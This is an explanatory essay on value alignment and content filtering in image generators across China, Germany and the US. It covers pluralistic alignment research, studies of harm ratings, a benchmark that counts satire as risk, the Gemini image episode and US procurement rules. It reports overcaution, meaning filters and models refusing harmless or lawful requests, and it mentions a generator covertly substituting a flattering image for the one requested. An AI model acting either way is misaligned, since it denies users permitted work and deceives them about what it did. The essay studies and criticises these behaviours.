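1. Which rule did the company apply? German law allows these symbols in teaching and reporting on history, so the refusal must come from company policy or from a mistake. A company that blames "local law" should be able to name the provision.

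2. At which stage did the refusal happen? If the museum gets an error within a fraction of a second, a filter probably stopped the request before the generator made anything. If the refusal arrives after the usual waiting time, a check on the finished picture is more likely. The company's logs should settle the question.

3. Which test did the company run? A useful one compares requests that differ in a single detail, such as the street scene and a swastika on a blank background. The company should repeat each pair in German and English, from Munich and from Chicago, and through every app and website that offers the generator.

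4. What is the error rate, and for whom? The company should report wrong refusals and missed violations separately for each country and subject, because a low average can hide a filter that fails mostly on German history. It should also give the number of requests tested. A filter that wrongly refuses 1 per cent of harmless requests has about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes on a random sample of 300.

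5. Where can people complain? The museum needs someone who can reverse the decision before the exhibition opens, while a person who appears in a fake nude needs the picture removed within hours. One form with one queue will serve at least one of them badly. China's Interim Measures require providers to offer a complaint channel and publish their response times. American law gives the museum no general right to an appeal, and EU law may not either.

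## What "value-aligned" can mean for an image generator used worldwide

The museum's questions test whether a company applied its rules correctly, but not whether the rules are good. Companies and governments often defend their rules by calling a system "value-aligned", meaning that it behaves according to some stated set of human values, but the term explains little unless someone says whose values they are.

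A satirical cartoon is a good test of what "value-aligned" can mean in different countries. Users in Shanghai, Munich and Chicago might each ask for a picture of their own country's leader as an emperor, asleep on a throne while courtiers applaud.

### Five meanings and one cartoon

If "value-aligned" means obeying local law, an image generator would refuse to make a cartoon in Shanghai that could count as harming the nation's image, but would make it in Munich and Chicago. Outsiders can check this kind of alignment because they can read the statutes. But the law leaves the company to decide whether to allow most pictures, and the same generator would count as aligned in two countries even if it handled the same request in opposite ways.

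Under international human rights standards, the generator should make the cartoon in all three cities. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, protects expression in any medium, including art. A state may restrict it only by law, and only when necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. In 2011 the committee that monitors the treaty added that heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism and that an insult to a public figure does not by itself justify a penalty. Germany and the United States have ratified the treaty, while China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

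The treaty binds states. For companies, the main text is the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011. Under these principles, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate and obey local law. Where the two conflict, a company should honour the rights as far as it can. In Shanghai that would mean refusing as few requests as the law allows and telling the user why. A user there can't turn to a more permissive rival, because every lawful service is under the same rules.

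If "value-aligned" means following the developer's declared values, whether an image is allowed depends more on the company than on the user's city. Midjourney's rule against inflammatory images of public figures could block the cartoon in all three places, while SpaceXSI has no rule against it. Users can check whether a generator follows its company's published policy, but they can't do this for satire if the policy doesn't cover it.

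Doing what the user asks, within limits, suits an image generator. If a user wants a cartoon that deceives nobody, the generator makes it. Almost everyone can accept this rule because it leaves the limits undefined. A Chinese regulator and an American free speech lawyer would both accept it but disagree about whether it allows mocking a leader, so the company still needs law, human rights or its own values to set the limits.

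The remaining possibility is to reflect the range of views among people. Some citizens of each country would enjoy the cartoon and others would find it disgraceful. A generator can represent that disagreement in several ways, which lead to different pictures.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for an AI system to represent diverse values. They developed the definitions for language models but expect them to apply to other systems.

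An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a request. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. A chatbot can fit several views into one long reply, but an image generator would have to return several pictures. A request for "our president" might produce three, showing the president as a statesman, a tired official and a buffoon.

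This adds little for the emperor cartoon, because a user who asks for satire has already chosen a viewpoint and doesn't need a flattering portrait as well. The definition also allows "top-down restrictions" on what counts as reasonable, which a government could use to rule out every depiction except the statesman.

Steerable pluralism means that the model faithfully adopts a perspective it is given, such as that of an opposition newspaper. A steerable generator makes the cartoon if mockery of leaders is among the permitted perspectives, and somebody has to decide which perspectives to permit. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes adapting models to particular cultures as a popular use of this approach. But when a company steers by country, it chooses the perspective for the user, so the user in Shanghai who wants satire gets whatever the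 company takes to be the Chinese view. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad categories can reduce people to stereotypes, as happened when DALL·E 3 gave an Australian politician a koala.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 30 per cent of Germans would draw the chancellor as a fool, 30 per cent of the pictures generated from the request "the chancellor" would show that too. If a user explicitly asked for satire, this method would leave it to chance whether they got it. The method makes more sense for details that a request leaves open, such as who sits at the head of the table at a family dinner. But it needs a reference population and data on what that population would choose, and a generator used worldwide has no obvious reference population. According to Sorensen and colleagues, standard alignment training may reduce this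 kind of pluralism in language models. Such training fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement as noise.

Most of the practical work concerns text. For example, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a single model, even a small one, to give several perspectives. *LIVS* (2025) applied pluralistic methods to pictures of public spaces, using community members' preferences on several criteria to fine-tune an image model. About half of the comparisons between pictures were neutral. *LIVS* attributes this to persistent tensions between local views, though some pairs may not have differed much on the criterion being judged.

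### How much people disagree about harm

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of disagreement about generated pictures. It presents DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 prompts, each with one generated image. The 637 raters, recruited from 30 demographic groups (combinations of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities), made 35,164 harm judgements. Each rater used a five-point scale to score how harmful a picture was to them personally and how harmful they thought others would find it.

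Demographic differences in harm ratings were statistically significant but mostly small. The table shows the probability that a rater from the first group scores a picture as more harmful than a rater from the second group does, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Groups compared | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
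| Generation Z (18 to 27) and Generation X (44 and over) | 0.503 | 0.502 |

Individuals disagreed much more than these group averages suggest. Overall agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Combining characteristics such as race and age revealed more than looking at either alone. For example, Black raters from Generation Z agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as they did with everyone else.

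Small average differences can still change decisions about particular pictures. In simulations with five raters at a time, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 pictures, out of 450 in the bias category, that the other raters would probably have passed. Two automatic classifiers and raters trained in safety policy also missed many pictures in this category that the diverse raters considered harmful.

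DIVE overstates how much people disagree about ordinary pictures, because the researchers prioritized items that had divided earlier raters. It covers sexual, violent and biased images, so it provides little evidence about political satire. Its raters lived in the United Kingdom and the United States, so it is also a poor guide to opinion in China.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked directly for the effect of culture on ratings. Among 1,062 candidate records, they found only eight datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where the raters came from. They assigned each rater to a cultural zone, a group of countries with similar histories and similar answers to the World Values Survey. They then modelled each rating as the sum of the rater's general strictness, the item's harmfulness, and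 the effects of age, gender, ethnicity (where known) and cultural zone.

Adding the zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets. Across all eight, it explained an average of 4.64 per cent of the remaining differences between raters. That average falls to about 2.7 per cent without CulturalFrames, where the zone explained 18.5 per cent. Raters from each culture judged their own set of generated images in CulturalFrames, so differences between the images may account for part of the effect. In DIVE, the other image dataset, adding the zone did not detectably improve the predictions (p = 0.581).

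The same study estimated how often a company would miss an objection if it left a culture out. It divided countries into four groups by whether their values were more traditional or secular, and more concerned with survival or self-expression. An item counted as culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one group would probably call it unsafe. About 10 per cent of items met this test in most datasets, and about 3 per cent did under a stricter threshold. In one case, none of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries objected to an insult to the Catholic Church, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

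The 10 per cent is a rough estimate, since as few as three raters could represent a zone, or group of countries. DIVE had the highest rate, 13.9 per cent, but taking raters' zones into account did not improve predictions there, so some of the flagged items probably reflect chance or other differences between raters.

Even perfect data on disagreement would not show what a generator should allow, because someone can find the emperor cartoon harmful and still want it to be legal. The data also don't show how to combine the ratings. If one group objects to an item, Saakyan and colleagues treat it as unsafe content that the other groups missed. That is a sensible precaution when a company is looking for slurs it doesn't recognise, but it would give a leader's supporters a veto over satire. If each of 30 groups had a veto and objected independently to 3 per cent of pictures, about 60 per cent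 would be blocked. A majority vote, however, would overrule a small minority targeted by a slur.

Ratings are more useful for finding out whom a filter neglects. Companies can't yet replace human raters with a model. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small language model to rate pictures as a member of a given group would, its scores correlated at only about 0.23 with that group's actual ratings.

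### A safety benchmark that counts satire as a risk

Developers also take on values when they choose a test. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,432 requests meant to produce risky pictures, in 14 subcategories. Two of these are political. "Political figures" covers any image of a political leader or public official, and "political metaphor" covers political views or criticism expressed through symbols. Annotators' reasons for calling pictures in the metaphor group risky included mockery or criticism of a political system (57 per cent) and satirical images of leaders (32 per cent).

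The emperor cartoon belongs in both subcategories. The score is the share of requests that produce a risky picture, so a lower score is better. To get a perfect score, a generator would have to refuse respectful portraits as well as satire that the law protects in the EU and the United States. The researchers' own keyword filter cut Stable Diffusion 1.4's score on political figures from 91.4 to 17.8 per cent. The filter's list of names includes Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Abraham Lincoln, and its list for political metaphor includes "satire" and "Brexit".

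The researchers, who work mostly at Tianjin University, based these risk categories on the policies of seven American and European developers, including OpenAI, Midjourney and Google, rather than on Chinese law. Some of those policies were as restrictive as the categories. DALL·E 3, for example, refused to draw public figures by name. Other policies forbade only using pictures for deception or campaigning, but the benchmark restricts what the pictures show. The researchers recruited annotators from different countries to reduce cultural bias, but gave them all the same definitions, which classed satire as a risk.

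A company can still use most of the benchmark outside China. It should report the political subcategories separately and add requests for lawful cartoons that the generator must not refuse, just as China's standard includes requests that a service must answer.

### Gemini and the order against "woke AI"

Values also differ within a country. In February 2024 Google launched an image generator in its Gemini chatbot and paused its pictures of people three weeks later. Critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke" after the generator misrepresented the race of historical figures, according to Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the generator to show a range of people, for example in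 a picture of football players, but had not allowed for requests where a range would be wrong. He added that the model had also become too cautious over time and refused harmless requests. Google began to restore pictures of people that August, first for paying users.

Raghavan proposed that a generator vary the people it shows when the request leaves them open and be accurate when the request specifies a person, group or period. Most of the critics could probably accept this rule, which settles the case of the Vikings but not a request for "a chief executive". If the generator follows current statistics, it will mostly show men, and if it shows men and women equally, it departs from those statistics. Americans disagree about which choice is neutral.

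President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma. According to the order, a major AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

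Two of the order's three examples concern pictures, but its requirements cover only models that produce language. They apply only to federal purchases, and the order states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models on the private market. The White House budget office broadened the order's scope slightly in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo by the office's director, requires agencies that buy image tools to use the same guidance, where practicable, to decide what documents to request. The memo lapses after two years unless the office extends it.

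US agencies may ask a vendor which outputs its filters restrict and what it changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. A company that trained one model to satisfy Chinese censors might have to disclose this. Read literally, the question also covers changes made to comply with the EU's ban on nudification tools or with California law.

Departments have since written the principles into their purchasing. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions in May. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates with a memo stating that compliance is mandatory.

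A separate proposal could have affected company policies more. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a clause under which an AI system "must not refuse" outputs because of a vendor's "discretionary policies" (Gibson Dunn, *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements*, 2026). A ban on campaign images is such a policy. The agency published a revised draft on 17 June, and its title now refers to data within large language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

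The order permits partisan or ideological judgements that the user asks for, so a generator that met the order's standard could still draw the emperor cartoon. Vought also mentions testing pairs of political prompts, which gives engineers a definition of neutrality they can check. For example, a generator that draws a Republican president asleep on the throne should also draw a Democratic one that way. The test doesn't help with the chief executive, because the two sides disagree about what counts as equal treatment in that case.

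### Is obeying the law a value?

One objection to defining alignment as legal compliance is that laws can be unjust. A generator that refuses to draw the cartoon in Shanghai helps the government that the cartoon mocks, and calling the refusal "value-aligned" suggests that obeying the law is morally good.

Defenders of compliance can answer that respect for law is itself a value. Nobody elected the staff of an AI company, and a company that overrides a country's laws whenever it objects to them on moral grounds exercises power without accountability. This argument is persuasive in Germany, where voters can change the insult law and courts can strike it down, but much less so in China, where the law also forbids people to campaign against it. A company can have good reasons to comply in both countries, but in China it would be more honest to describe the refusal as compliance than as a value.

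### Does a universal standard export Western norms?

People who object to one worldwide standard argue that it would spread the habits of the countries where most developers and activists live. Some evidence suggests that generators already do this through details nobody requested. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave six image systems 960 social situations without specified values, such as a teacher and students talking in a classroom. AI judges then looked for visual evidence of values, such as whether the teacher lectured or leaned in to listen.

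All six systems favoured equality over hierarchy, individual autonomy over duty to the group, and enjoyment over restraint. Writing the request in Chinese instead of English did not reverse any of these tendencies. Setting the scene in China changed the strength of the tendencies more than their direction. The judges agreed with human reviewers on 84.2 per cent of decisions, but this check covered only 60 images.

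"Western" describes these results only in part, because the pictures share a set of values that doesn't match any single country's. The systems also favoured long-term planning, but the United States scores low on that in the framework the researchers used, which comes from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. One of the six systems, HiDream, comes from a Chinese company.

The best reply to the objection distinguishes a generator's defaults from the requests it allows. A standard that permits the emperor cartoon doesn't force anyone in Shanghai to make or view it, whereas a ban stops those who want to. More than 170 states have joined the 1966 treaty, and the Chinese diplomat P. C. Chang helped draft the declaration it builds on. The objection is much stronger against the defaults, because a user who asks for a classroom may never notice that the picture favours one idea of how teachers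 should behave. Companies could reduce that problem by offering varied pictures, without refusing any requests.

### Does local adaptation make a company a censor?

A company can use geofencing or a separate app to apply Chinese political rules only in China, so that they don't affect users elsewhere. Critics say the company is still censoring for the government. This criticism is harder to dismiss because the Chinese standard leaves each company to choose most of the blocked words, and so to decide which jokes about the leader to suppress.

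Companies reply that leaving China would not lead to any more cartoons, because Chinese competitors would apply the same rules. Users would lose a tool they mostly want for shop signs, lesson plans and family pictures. Staff in China could also face punishment if the company defied the law.

Google used a version of this argument when it opened a censored search engine in mainland China in 2006. It told users when it had removed results. In 2010, after a cyberattack targeting human rights activists' email accounts, Google stopped censoring results and redirected users to its Hong Kong site.

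The reply is convincing for a company that blocks only what it must, tells users when it has blocked something and doesn't apply the political rules to its products elsewhere. It doesn't excuse a company that hides the censorship by having its generator return a smiling portrait instead of the requested satirical cartoon. It also fails if the authorities demand the names of people who asked for the cartoon. Handing over those names could send a user to prison, so a company that can't refuse such demands has a strong reason to leave.
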